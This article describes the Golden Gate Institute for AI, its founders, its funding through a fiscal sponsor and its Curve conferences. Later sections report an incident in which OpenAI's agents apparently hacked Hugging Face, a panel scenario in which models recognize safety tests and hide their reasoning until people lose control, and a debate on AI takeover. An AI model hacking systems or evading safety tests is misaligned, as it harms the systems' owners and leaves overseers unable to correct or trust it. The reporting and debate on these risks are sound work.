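# The founding and work of the Golden Gate Institute for AI

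## The founders and the problem they set out to address

The Golden Gate Institute for AI is a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that tries to clarify where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading and to get people who disagree about it to talk to each other. It runs The Curve, an invitation-only annual conference in Berkeley, and publishes the newsletter Second Thoughts. Its founders are Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur; Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who came from political campaigning and nonprofit investment; and Rachel Weinberg, who organized the first Curve in November 2024, before the institute existed.

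Newman announced the institute in spring 2025 in the Second Thoughts essay *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. The essay came after the launch of AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario published in early April, and before May 15, the date of the institute's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025). Late April is most likely, because Newman describes a mid-April podcast interview as brand new.

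### The founders

Newman traces most of his ventures to a frustration, which for Writely was emailing Word files back and forth. His co-founder Claudia Carpenter tells the story in *Writely*, a ClickUp podcast episode. She met Newman and Sam Schillace at Intuit, the accounting-software company, where the two had come looking for work after the dot-com crash. A couple of years later the three set up on their own in a room above Newman's garage. They realized that the JavaScript built into web browsers could run a simple word processor, which would let several people work on one document at the same time. Carpenter's brother, a business-school professor, made a class do its assignments in Writely. The program saved automatically, and the students complained to the dean that it had no save button. The founders took no venture capital and, by Carpenter's account, were always about two weeks from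 overloading their servers. Two rounds of talks with Google failed before they agreed to sell. According to *New Beginnings* (Jen, 2006), a post on Google's product blog, Writely started in August 2005, joined Google in March 2006 and that October became half of Google Docs & Spreadsheets, now Google Docs.

At Google, Newman led the technical work on the company's first transactional database to span several regions, and the effort to unify file management across its office programs. He then founded Scalyr, which sold software for searching server logs. It launched in 2011 and raised about $27 million, according to SecurityWeek; the cybersecurity company SentinelOne (2021) bought it for $155 million in equity and cash. Newman counts eight software startups in all. In the Roots of Progress Institute's profile of him, he writes that he "fell down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced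 its language model GPT-4, in March 2023. He came to the subject as an experienced engineer, not as an AI researcher, and his argument for the institute depends on that background: if someone with forty years in technology cannot follow the debate, few policymakers can.

Stinebrickner-Kauffman spent most of her earlier career campaigning. She founded SumOfUs (now Ekō), an online group that pressures corporations on issues such as working conditions and climate change, and grew it to 5 million members. Bridge Partners' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman Appointed as President of New Media Ventures (NMV)* (2020), a notice from the recruiters who placed her there, also lists years of work in Democratic politics and the climate and labor movements, with MoveOn.org, the Alliance for Climate Protection and the AFL-CIO. It adds that she was a senior product manager at the petition site Change.org.

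The "social impact VC fund" in Newman's announcement is New Media Ventures, a nonprofit that invests in progressive startups and activists. Hollyhock's *Former President of New Media Ventures, Taren Stinebrickner* names Vote.org and ActBlue Civics among its early investments. Christie George recounts in *Announcing NMV's New President, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman* that, before Stinebrickner-Kauffman became president, the fund's seed money had helped SumOfUs grow, and she had been the fund's entrepreneur-in-residence in 2017 and sat on its investment committee in 2019. She stepped down as president in 2022.

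She came to AI by using ChatGPT and similar tools to get past writer's block on a novel, and saw what they could do for nonprofits with too few staff. She founded AI Impact Lab, a consulting practice that assessed where AI could save such organizations effort, recommended tools and trained their teams. Its welcome page credits Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as co-author of the text.

Newman introduces Weinberg with a single achievement, founding and running the first Curve conference. This may be the most important detail in the three biographies, because the conference came before the organization. The founders describe the institute as "partly inspired by" that meeting of 220 people in Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025).

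### The argument of the founding essay

Newman's first premise is that AI is changing too fast for experts to settle on a common view or for anyone else to keep up. He reports that insiders joke that keeping up is impossible. His second is that the stakes are high in both directions. AI could transform health care and give every child a full-time tutor, unless needless restrictions prevent it. It could also upend labor markets, help terrorists make biological weapons and enable mass surveillance, unless someone finds ways to prevent that. Neither caution nor speed is therefore a safe default for policymakers.

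Newman writes that the experts a policymaker in that position would ordinarily ask are talking past one another, and that those who have to decide "can't navigate." He expects missed opportunities and avoidable disasters to follow, and he thinks confusion is already causing needless fights and bad decisions. His example of a bad decision is the failure to adopt basic transparency measures, which would have informed later decisions.

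His main example concerns timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, arrives in as little as three years. The group behind it includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose 2021 forecast Newman calls prescient, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. But two researchers from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Newman considers the two pairs equally well qualified. Although he spends a large part of every day following the subject, he admits that he does not understand how the two projections relate.

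The figures refer to different milestones, which makes the conflict worse, because *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving decades before the Epoch researchers expect a less demanding milestone. Some of the contrast comes from how the forecasts were presented. Three years was the early end of what Newman took from the scenario, and when AI Futures Project posted *AI 2027* on a discussion forum, the team called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped only that their story would "rhyme with reality." A podcast title is not a considered forecast either. Even so, a government would plan quite differently depending on which side it believed.

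A good summary could also show why two experts' timelines differ, which a reader can't tell from "3" and "30" alone. A timeline is built from smaller forecasts. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, covers topics including how fast the length of the tasks AI can complete will grow, how fast effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) will grow, and how long it will take to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence. Two experts could agree on the first two and still end up decades apart because they disagree on the last.

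Newman believes the missing knowledge exists but is scattered across groups that exchange too little information. People spend most of their time with others who share their viewpoint, incentives and field, but AI involves many such groups. He has in mind the staff of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), Washington think tanks, startups, safety organizations and universities. The first Curve persuaded him that bringing the right people from these groups together in the right setting would help a great deal.

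### Mission, activities and focus areas

The institute says its mission is to support leaders through the transition to powerful AI, and it does this in two ways. The first is by holding what it calls convenings, meetings where it picks the topic, chooses the guests and guides the discussion. Newman stresses that the staff study the topic beforehand so they can steer the group toward a goal, and says they publish the results as often as they can. An early convening led to a post on the kinds of human activity that AI did not yet do well.

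The second is what the founders call accessible analysis, which means explaining AI specialists' ideas to a broad audience "without dumbing them down." Newman wants to wait until the competing interpretations are in, rather than be first with news, and then identify what they have in common and the question on which they really disagree. One of the first pieces he promised would compare AI 2027 and the Epoch interview with two other well-known works, *Situational Awareness*, which expects very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually.

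The meetings and the newsletter are supposed to help each other. The meetings supply the newsletter with material, since the people doing the work are best placed to explain it and, Newman reports, are eager to take part when asked. He is less explicit about how the writing helps the meetings. Presumably it helps with preparation, because someone who has worked out in writing where two camps disagree knows what to ask them.

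The institute's work covers four subjects. The first, timelines and capabilities, is about how rapidly AI will advance. The second, economic impacts, is about how quickly people and firms will adopt AI, what that will do to the economy, and how to make the benefits broad. The third, democracy and governance, is about how institutions must adapt. The fourth, "realizing benefits", is about how to make useful applications possible and get people to adopt them, which is close to what Stinebrickner-Kauffman had been doing for nonprofits.

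More than a year later, the institute's website listed the same four subjects, nearly word for word, and the same founding team, but the emphasis had changed. Newman's essay opens with his own frustration and describes The Curve as one of several core activities. In August 2026, the institute's home page opened with The Curve, including its dates and prominent speakers, and placed the mission below it. The intended audience had also narrowed: Newman had promised to help "you," the newsletter reader, make sense of the tumult, while the mission statement refers to leaders. The Packard Foundation, which has given $450,000 in core support, uses the institute's newer description of itself as a think tank for "the most critical challenges" of the transition. The home page also lists risks and national security among the conference's main questions, although neither has its own heading among the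 four subjects.

The institute's view of who should do the sense-making has also changed, more subtly. In 2025 Newman wanted it to be the organization people turn to when there are "seven conflicting takes" on a question, and its website still has a version of that promise. But the Golden Gate Institute for AI's 2026 conference page compares everyone in the field to the blind men, each attending to one part of the elephant. Newman opened that year's conference with a similar thought, quoted in Eli Pariser's *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026). "It's becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments," he told the guests, adding that fortunately there was more than one person in the room. This gives meetings a larger part in the plan, and a newsletter by a few writers a smaller one.

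### Would better conversation help?

Newman anticipates an objection in a heading of his essay: is the solution really just to get people talking? He answers that people sometimes neglect a thing because it is too obvious. As evidence, he cites the first Curve, several smaller events since, and the enthusiasm of those who came. Most of this shows that the guests had a good time and met people they would not otherwise have met. More direct evidence comes from a participant, Nathan Young, who listed things he changed his mind about after talking to people outside his usual circles. However, this is only one guest's list, and the organizers had chosen the guests.

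A well-run discussion can help when people disagree because they use words differently or have not heard each other's evidence, and this was partly true of the timelines example. But much of the gap between 3 years and 30 could be resolved only with evidence that did not exist in 2025, and that no one in Berkeley could have produced by arguing. The most participants could do was say what they expected to see, so that later events would count for one side or the other.

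Some of that evidence has since arrived. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, pointed to the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The project acknowledges that the measure has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, and task length was still growing rapidly. The project also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. The project chose evidence that suits its own forecast, but measurements and sales are the kind of evidence that could persuade a skeptic.

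The 2026 Curve points the same way. Newsroom America's *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, describes several speakers suggesting that the world may want to limit how intelligent AI systems become. Platformer found the apparent agreement newsworthy and attributed the new urgency to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement). If Platformer is right, events outside the conference changed these people's minds, and the conference let them discover that others had changed theirs too. That discovery could matter a good deal, since a company is more likely to accept a limit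 if it believes its rivals would. However, the speakers gave few details of what a limit would involve, and agreeing on such details is usually difficult.

Newman's argument is weaker where interests or values conflict. A lab that earns its money by releasing models and a campaigner who wants releases to slow down may understand each other well, and a frank conversation might only make their conflict clearer. In his own example of a bad decision, legislators failed to require transparency. Newman blames confusion and does not consider that the reason may have been companies' reluctance to disclose anything. He mentions incentives among the things that people in the same bubble share, but his remedy, getting information to flow between bubbles, would not change them.

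The closest thing to a reply in the institute's own publications is a guest essay, Anton Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future*, subtitled "If we can keep it." Leicht writes about the kinds of cooperation that seem possible at an event like The Curve and the need to carry that spirit beyond it. In their introduction, the editors say that the institute is not endorsing specific policy proposals. Withholding endorsement probably makes it easier to attract guests from opposing camps, and it leaves any bargaining between those camps to others.

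## Staff, legal form and money

### Who does what

Stinebrickner-Kauffman runs the institute as chief executive. On the newsletter's about page, as of April 2026, Newman lists himself as chairman and president and Weinberg as director of events. In October 2025, about six months after the announcement, the institute had a team of four and was looking for its first chief operating officer, according to Silbergeld's *JOB* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for social-enterprise jobs. The founders wanted ten or more people by the end of 2026. The new officer would report to Stinebrickner-Kauffman, manage most of the team and free the founders for research, fundraising and public work. The salary was $150,000 to $225,000, with a start no later than January 2026. The institute does not appear to have announced whether it filled the post.

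Weinberg's position in 2026 is uncertain. She was the sponsor contact for the first two conferences. For the third, the institute directed sponsors to Meghan, "Director of The Curve", whose surname the conference page omits. Weinberg may have handed over the conference and kept a wider events job, or she may have left the staff. In July 2026 the institute's home page still listed her as part of the founding team, but that would be true in either case. The April about page supports the first explanation, if it was up to date.

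Two outside biographies list Abi Olvera as the institute's research director. One is *Abi Olvera*, from MATS, an AI safety training program on whose board she sits, and the other is *Abigail Olvera*, from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Olvera is a former U.S. diplomat who founded a group called DC Abundance and is an editorial fellow at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The biographies share whole sentences, so they probably both come from one text that she supplied. They are decent evidence that she has held the job, but neither is dated, so they don't show when she started or whether she still has it. The institute's home page lists only the founders.

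It is also unclear what Newman chairs. The institute names no board members. Silbergeld's notice describes helping the founders "develop a strong board of directors" as a task for when the institute becomes an independent charity.

### A project of the Social Good Fund

Newman called the institute a nonprofit when he announced it, but it began without charitable status of its own. It works through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for projects that lack their own tax-exempt status. The sponsor is the Social Good Fund, according to Silbergeld's notice, and the Packard Foundation lists its grant to the institute under Social Good Fund Inc.

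The arrangement lets a new project take tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants before it has 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. A donor gives to the sponsor and names the project. The sponsor holds the gift as a restricted fund, which it can spend only on that project's charitable purpose. It may let the project's leaders manage the money day to day, but it must keep ultimate control, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. On paper, therefore, the Social Good Fund has final control over donations to the institute, not the founders.

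The contract determines how much else belongs to the sponsor. Under what specialists call Model A, the project and its sponsor are "a single legal entity", as Social Good Fund puts it in *Mutual Expectations*, part of the handbook for its projects. The sponsor signs the contracts, pays the bills, selects the staff and usually owns the work, according to guidance for grant applicants from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (2020). The sponsor is also liable if a project leaves bills unpaid, injures someone or infringes a copyright, as the City of San Diego notes in a guide to fiscal sponsorship.

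Model C is a looser arrangement in which the project is its own organization and the sponsor passes money to it as grants. The sponsor may stop the grants and redirect the money to another purpose within its mission. Under Social Good Fund's *Model C Projects*, the project requests each payment, waits up to ten business days for it, and keeps receipts for all its spending.

The institute has not published its contract, but Silbergeld's notice suggests Model A. The chief operating officer was to handle "legal formation" when the institute left its sponsor, and to set up the institute's own financial systems, personnel administration and benefits. A separate organization would already have been legally formed and would probably have had some of these systems. If so, the institute is legally part of the Social Good Fund, which would sign the contract for The Curve's venue.

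This makes the institute's finances hard to see from outside. American charities file an annual return, Form 990, which anyone can read. Under Model A, a project's spending goes into the sponsor's return along with every other project's. The Social Good Fund says in its *Welcome* that it supports more than 500 projects, so readers can learn almost nothing about any one of them from its totals. The sponsor sees much more, because it asks projects for periodic budgets and activity reports, reviews their grant proposals before they apply, and wants to hear about special events in advance.

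InfluenceWatch's *Social Good Fund*, a profile on a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, puts the fee for this service at either 8 or 6.5 percent of a project's revenue, plus $29 a month. At the higher rate, an organization that took in $3 million a year would pay about $240,000, more than the top salary offered for the chief operating officer. The institute may have negotiated a lower fee.

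The founders expected to leave the sponsor, Social Good Fund, in the second half of 2026 or the first half of 2027. They would need to form a corporation, apply to the tax authorities, register with states and recruit the board. According to Social Good Fund's *Terminating Your Sponsorship Agreement*, its accounts team reconciles the books and sends the remaining balance to the new charity, which usually also takes any equipment the project bought. The institute does not appear to have announced the move. Once independent, it will file its own Form 990, which will show the public its total revenue, the names of its directors and what it pays its leaders. Like other public charities, it may remove donors' names from the copy it releases.

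### The budget and the Packard grant

Silbergeld's notice puts the annual budget at $3 million to $4 million. That is a lot for four people and a conference, so it was probably the budget for the larger organization the founders were planning. Whether they raised that much is not public.

The only grant with a clear public record is $450,000 from the Packard Foundation. According to the Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc*, the foundation awarded it in 2026 for 36 months, from its funding area for democracy, rights and governance. The grant is core support, which means the staff can spend it on whatever work they think most useful rather than on one specified project.

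The recipient's name alone isn't enough to identify the grant. The foundation lists four grants to the Social Good Fund, totaling $1.33 million, and the largest, $750,000, is for a reproductive-health project unrelated to AI. Another funder's database could also list a grant to the institute under the Social Good Fund's name, so a search for "Golden Gate Institute" might miss it.

The Packard money averages $150,000 a year over three years, about 4 or 5 percent of the budget. That would just cover the lowest salary in the notice for the chief operating officer, before benefits. The institute does not identify the sources of the rest on its website. Some of it could be Newman's money from the sale of Scalyr, but his ability to pay is poor evidence that he does. He wrote in the founding essay that the newsletter would now "have the resources" to publish more, but did not say who was supplying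 them.

### What The Curve might bring in

The conference is the only part of the institute's income with public prices. For 2026 an individual ticket cost $450, $600 or $1,200, depending on whether the guest applied by July 1, August 21 or September 9. Institutional tickets cost $750 to $2,000 on the same schedule, and supporter tickets $2,000 to $6,000. The price covered seven meals and 24-hour access to the venue. The organizers offered discounts to people who could not afford the full price and, in rare cases, help with travel.

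Sponsors pay much more. The Golden Gate Institute for AI offered four packages on a sponsorship page without a date:

| Package | Price | Number offered | Session at the conference | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $80,000 | 1 | Prime time, main stage | 12 |
| Gold | $40,000 | 3 | Prime time, secondary stage | 6 |
| Silver | $20,000 | 4 | One session | 3 |
| Bronze | $8,000 | Unlimited | None | 1 |

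The offer is almost certainly for the 2025 conference, because it promises about 250 participants, the number Second Thoughts announced for that year, and tells sponsors to write to Weinberg as the institute's director of events. For 2024, according to The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, the organizers planned for 150 people and offered a single standard package at $10,000. The 2024 pitch was that a sponsor could "get your brand in front of" great thinkers, but by 2026 the institute was stressing that sponsors make it possible for people to attend who otherwise could not. The 2026 conference page lists no package prices, and the institute described its 2025 prices as flexible.

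These sums can be roughly compared with the grant, though the calculation is only an illustration and mixes two years' prices. If the institute sold every package in limited supply, it would receive $80,000 from the platinum sponsor, $120,000 from three gold sponsors and $80,000 from four silver ones, a total of $280,000. Attendance in 2025 was 350, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. If 350 people each paid the regular individual price of $600, tickets would bring in $210,000. Both figures exceed the grant's yearly average of $150,000, and the sponsorship figure is nearly twice that average.

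The ticket estimate could be too high or too low. The limited packages include 42 tickets, and if those holders are among the 350, only 308 people would pay separately, which lowers the total to $184,800. Discounts would reduce it further, while institutional and supporter tickets would raise it. The estimate is of revenue, before the institute pays for a venue and seven meals per person. In 2025 the institute had a co-host, Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and the two have not published how they divided income and costs. Ticket sales are not public for any year.

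Even on a generous estimate of $490,000 from sponsors and tickets, the conference would cover at most a sixth of a $3 million budget. If the institute is spending anywhere near that much, it must depend mainly on gifts and grants.

### Sponsors and independence

All but the cheapest of the 2025 sponsorship packages included a session, so up to eight places on the program were for sale. Trade conferences routinely sell sessions, but the practice is more awkward at The Curve, where the hosts mainly promise to choose the people and subjects for the sake of a good conversation. The audience is also unusually valuable to sponsors. The institute told prospective sponsors that they would meet lab executives, government officials and journalists "shaping the narrative among AI insiders and the public." A company fighting a bill might consider $40,000 a low price for a prime-time hour with those people.

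Much would depend on rules that the institute's offer does not specify: who picks the topic and speakers of a sponsor's session, whether the program labels it as sponsored, and whether the sponsor's guests go through the same selection as everyone else. Guest selection matters because 42 tickets would be about one in six of the places planned for 2025.

This may not matter much. Eight sessions are a small part of a program that runs for two and a half days, and the organizers encourage guests to skip sessions and talk to each other instead. Many in the audience know the subject well enough to recognize a sales pitch. A platinum sponsor would also provide less than 3 percent of a $3 million budget, so the institute could survive offending one.

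The institute would find it harder to offend a donor who gave a million dollars a year, if it has one, than a conference sponsor. A think tank that depends on one or two large gifts may avoid some subjects without anyone asking it to, and readers of its analysis would have no way to notice. The names of the institute's main donors would be more useful for judging its independence than a list of its conference sponsors.

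The sponsors' names would still be useful, above all to show whether any frontier lab is among them. The institute's conference pages do not settle this, because attending does not imply sponsoring. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. The speakers announced for 2026 included the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. The organizers invite labs and grantmakers because they want both in the conversation, and a lab's chief scientist can give a talk without the lab paying for anything. The Packard Foundation, the only funder whose support is on record, had nobody on the 2026 list.

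## The Curve, the institute's annual conference

The Curve takes place over a weekend at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley where many session rooms are the size of a living room. The organizers want people who usually argue online, or never meet, to spend long enough together to work out what they disagree about.

### How it works

The Curve is by invitation only. People apply or someone recommends them, and the organizers seek a mix of opinions, professions and influence among the guests. The Golden Gate Institute for AI says its guests expect AI to be a transformative technology, are trying to shape its direction, excel in their fields and are open to learning from each other. Journalists go through the same process and wear a press badge by default.

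Sessions lean toward workshops, debates and fireside chats. In a debate, each side has to answer the other's actual argument, which separate talks don't require. Most speakers then hold office hours, so a listener who disagrees can pursue a point beyond a single question. The organizers give guests a roster to help them find each other, encourage them to skip sessions for a good conversation, and keep the venue open late. In 2025, Second Thoughts asked readers to propose sessions, including ones they thought someone else should run.

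One track runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organizers want speakers to be able to go beyond their public positions. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes one such session, on the White House's AI policy, in *Bending the Curve*. Everyone was diplomatic, but the criticism was barely concealed. One person said that if America lost on AI, it would probably be because it had failed to supply enough electricity, failed to bring in the best researchers or sold away its advantage in chips.

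Other sessions are on the record, and the institute has posted videos of many of them. In *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, Joshua Achiam shares the recording of a 2025 talk on how AI could upset the assumptions behind markets, politics and personal relationships. Achiam was then OpenAI's head of mission alignment.

The first two conferences both outgrew their plans:

| Edition | Host | Places planned | Attendance |
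|---|---|---|---|
| November 22–24, 2024 | None named; Weinberg ran it | 150 | 220 |
| October 3–5, 2025 | The institute and Manifund | 250 | 350 |
| October 2–4, 2026 | The institute | Not public | "A few hundred" |

The last figure is a guest's description. The institute does not appear to have published a count for 2026.

### November 2024

It is not clear which organization, if any, was behind the first conference. The organizers named no host on The Curve's sponsorship page and gave only "Rachel" as a contact. Weinberg was a cofounder of Manifund in mid-2024, according to the website of Manifest, a forecasting festival at the same venue. Manifund co-hosted the second Curve, so it may well have supported the first.

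The organizers had promised sponsors a mixture of people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted faster progress. Two guests thought the expected argument between them never took place. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Mowshowitz (2024), who fears that AI could end in catastrophe, describes having hoped to meet "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Mowshowitz found plenty of disagreement, but it was friendlier and more reasonable than expected. One guest who had seemed combative online was perfectly sensible in person. Mowshowitz was a little disappointed, having hoped to hear the other side's best arguments and learn how to answer them. The technology journalist Casey Newton made a similar complaint in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, calling the conference useful but "a bit one-sided". Newton could not recall anyone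 saying that AI development should speed up.

Mowshowitz drew his most specific lesson from a tabletop exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 had designed about AI advancing very rapidly in 2026. Players took the roles of labs, governments and the AIs themselves, and rolled dice to settle whatever nobody could predict. Mowshowitz played OpenAI as Sam Altman might run it, lost a power struggle on a dice roll, and then played Elon Musk. The players handed more and more decisions to the AIs because anyone who held back would lose to a rival who did not. The game ended well for humanity only because an early roll had made the AIs benevolent.

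Mowshowitz wrote afterward that the temptation to trust the AIs and hope for the best was stronger than he had realized. He did change his mind, but he was already worried and became more so, and the change came from a game whose designer shares his worry. Nathan Young's list of opinions changed by conversations is better evidence that the conference can change people's minds.

### October 2025

The second conference had more of the direct argument that Mowshowitz had found lacking. In one session, Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and AI 2027's lead author discussed what they agreed on. Eli Pariser, an author and nonprofit director, reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that both thought the size of the coding tasks AI could complete alone might quadruple within a year, and that both saw a large gap between progress in the lab and use in the real world. They disagreed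 about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side considered a long way off, if it ever came. Pariser concluded that the "normal technology" camp expects faster progress than people often assume.

This is close to what Newman had in mind when he founded the institute. Two camps with a reputation for disagreeing about everything expected similar things in the year ahead, and a listener could see which later step they disagreed on.

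In another session Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee on whether it will be hard to keep AI agents under control. Lee argued that intelligence alone would not let an AI take over the world, because the world is chaotic and other vigilant AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent, would try to stop it. Pariser found this argument compelling. Mowshowitz, who was at another talk, had expected the debate to be one-sided, almost certainly in Shlegeris's favor.

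The most crowded session was Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon who opposes much of AI on Christian and somewhat apocalyptic grounds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Second Thoughts afterward that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears about AI damaging society and could form a coalition.

Other guests reported finding unexpected allies. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, had come to warn people how much an AI assistant will know about its user, and was surprised that leaders on both the right and the left already shared the concern. Lab employees and campaigners gave Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, dozens of suggestions that her union had not considered, and she hoped to use some in its training for members. Sabrina Ross of Meta noticed that people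 who fear AI and people who welcome it often both want transparency, the first group to catch danger early and the second to build trust.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown, recalled learning beside a firepit that a well-known researcher had become more optimistic about his own unusual approach to building safe superintelligence. She probably would not have learned this from his published papers, or at least not as soon. But none of the four describes giving up an opinion of her own.

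The closing speech led to a blunter exchange. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled being afraid, as a child, of the shapes in his dark bedroom. By Pariser's account, the child turns on the light and finds that the shapes are monsters. The first question from the audience was why Clark was building the monsters if he was so afraid. Clark answered that a company at the frontier can discover the dangers and disclose them, which would alert politicians and the public and lead to regulation. He conceded that disclosure might also expose Anthropic to lawsuits, and suggested some legal protection for companies that report on themselves. Pariser thought Clark was sincere, but found the plan one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard, like founding an oil company to be honest about climate change.

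Guests also discussed a bargain over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Leicht describes many private conversations about it. People worried about safety would get federal rules for the most capable models, and people worried about overregulation would no longer face a patchwork of state laws. Leicht met few guests who would have refused, but distrust held them back. Many had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Each side wondered whether the other would keep its word, or whether it could get more for itself by outmaneuvering the other.

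In the weeks that followed, Leicht saw reasons for both hope and doubt. A public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence confirmed some people's fears about the safety movement, and angry posts about Anthropic made others doubt that the accelerationists wanted a compromise. But Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, wrote a conciliatory post asking for more conversations between people with short timelines and skeptics such as Kapoor. Leicht credits The Curve with having already hosted one. It is unknown whether the conference influenced Krishnan, but the Golden Gate Institute for AI listed him as a speaker a year later.

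### October 2026

The conference drew a broad range of speakers, including Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI; April Verrett, who leads the service workers' union SEIU; and Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both members of Congress. The speakers also included Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder has backed a campaign fund opposed to AI regulation, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI.

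Pariser, back for a second year, found the gathering chatty and warm, but with an underlying fear "bordering on panic." The fear came partly from an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One lab leader said the incident had made him substantially more concerned that the labs would lose control.

The other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI would help to build the next one faster. A panel on how to monitor and stop the process began with a scenario for 2027 in which people lose control to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Early in the year, AI agents write most of a lab's code, while people design the experiments. By midyear, the agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end of the year, the agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work.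 Meanwhile, the models learn to recognize safety tests, their reasoning becomes harder to inspect, and human reviewers stop objecting.

Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to believe this timeline, and thought the cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. In 2025 he had reported a general sense that recursive self-improvement was at least a few years away and possibly much longer. He warns that he saw only a small part of the 2026 conference, but he was talking to the same sort of people both years, and they now expected recursive self-improvement much sooner. This also reversed the trend in 2025, when Mowshowitz noted that many of the most aggressive forecasters were pushing their dates back.

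The best-argued objection dates from the 2025 conference. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* that to replace a researcher, an AI must outperform a researcher who is also using AI. He expected engineers to become enormously productive, but he thought growing complexity and the cost of computing power would offset much of the gain. He therefore expected fairly steady progress and doubted that AI would fully automate AI researchers within five to ten years, a forecast that will prove wrong very soon if the 2026 guests are right.

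A friend of Pariser's at a major lab heard a rival lab present its plan for keeping AI under control, and told him it was basically the same as their own lab's. The friend said that all the labs had a plan for the next 14 months and nobody had a reasonable one after that. This is the opinion of one anonymous person, who may not know every lab's plans. Fourteen months from October 2026 is December 2027, about when AI agents set the research agenda in the panel's scenario.

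Toner's talks also show how the discussion had changed. In 2025 she argued that AI might always be "jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. In 2026 she tried to define a minimum viable superintelligence, an AI that handles text, images and sound, works on its own for long periods and keeps learning. It would be far better than people at many things and could delegate to copies of itself. It might never be able to braid a child's hair, and she wondered whether that would matter. She expected such a system in perhaps five to ten years, a cautious estimate compared with those of others at the conference.

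The speakers who raised the idea of limiting AI's intelligence went further. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, suggests they might have meant that governments or labs could restrict the use of the best models for AI research, limit the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, or forbid the release of models above a certain level. A strict version would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits and that the US government opposes them.

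### Who was missing, and who agreed

The organizers promise to bring together people who disagree, but they look for guests who already expect AI to be transformative. In his essay on the first conference, Newton divided AI's critics into insiders who think it is "real and dangerous" and outsiders who think it is "fake and sucks". He found the insiders at The Curve, and the organizers' preference leaves out the outsiders. Whether AI will amount to much is one of the public's main disagreements about it, and the answer affects how much governments should prepare.

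The organizers have a reasonable answer, which is that the conference is about how to get the best outcome from transformative AI, and someone who doesn't expect such AI has little reason to spend a weekend on it. "Transformative" is also broad enough to describe the internet, so Kapoor counts as someone who expects it. The Golden Gate Institute for AI also lists Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of today's language models, among its past guests. Marcus expects powerful AI eventually but doubts that generative AI will deliver it. He was the main target of Newton's essay, and replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that parts of it were right but that it was among the most poorly considered things Newton had written.

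Although the program included a few skeptics, opinion among the guests was not balanced. In 2025 guests could put a pin in a board to show how important they thought AI would be. Most of the dozens who did so chose 10, which ranked AI with the rise of the human species, and a handful chose 9, which ranked it with fire or agriculture. Mowshowitz spotted a single pin at 8, the level of electricity and the internet, but the person who had set up the board replied that it was a sample to show people how to vote, so no guest had chosen 8. The result was lopsided, though guests could see the earlier pins before adding their own, and most may not have voted.

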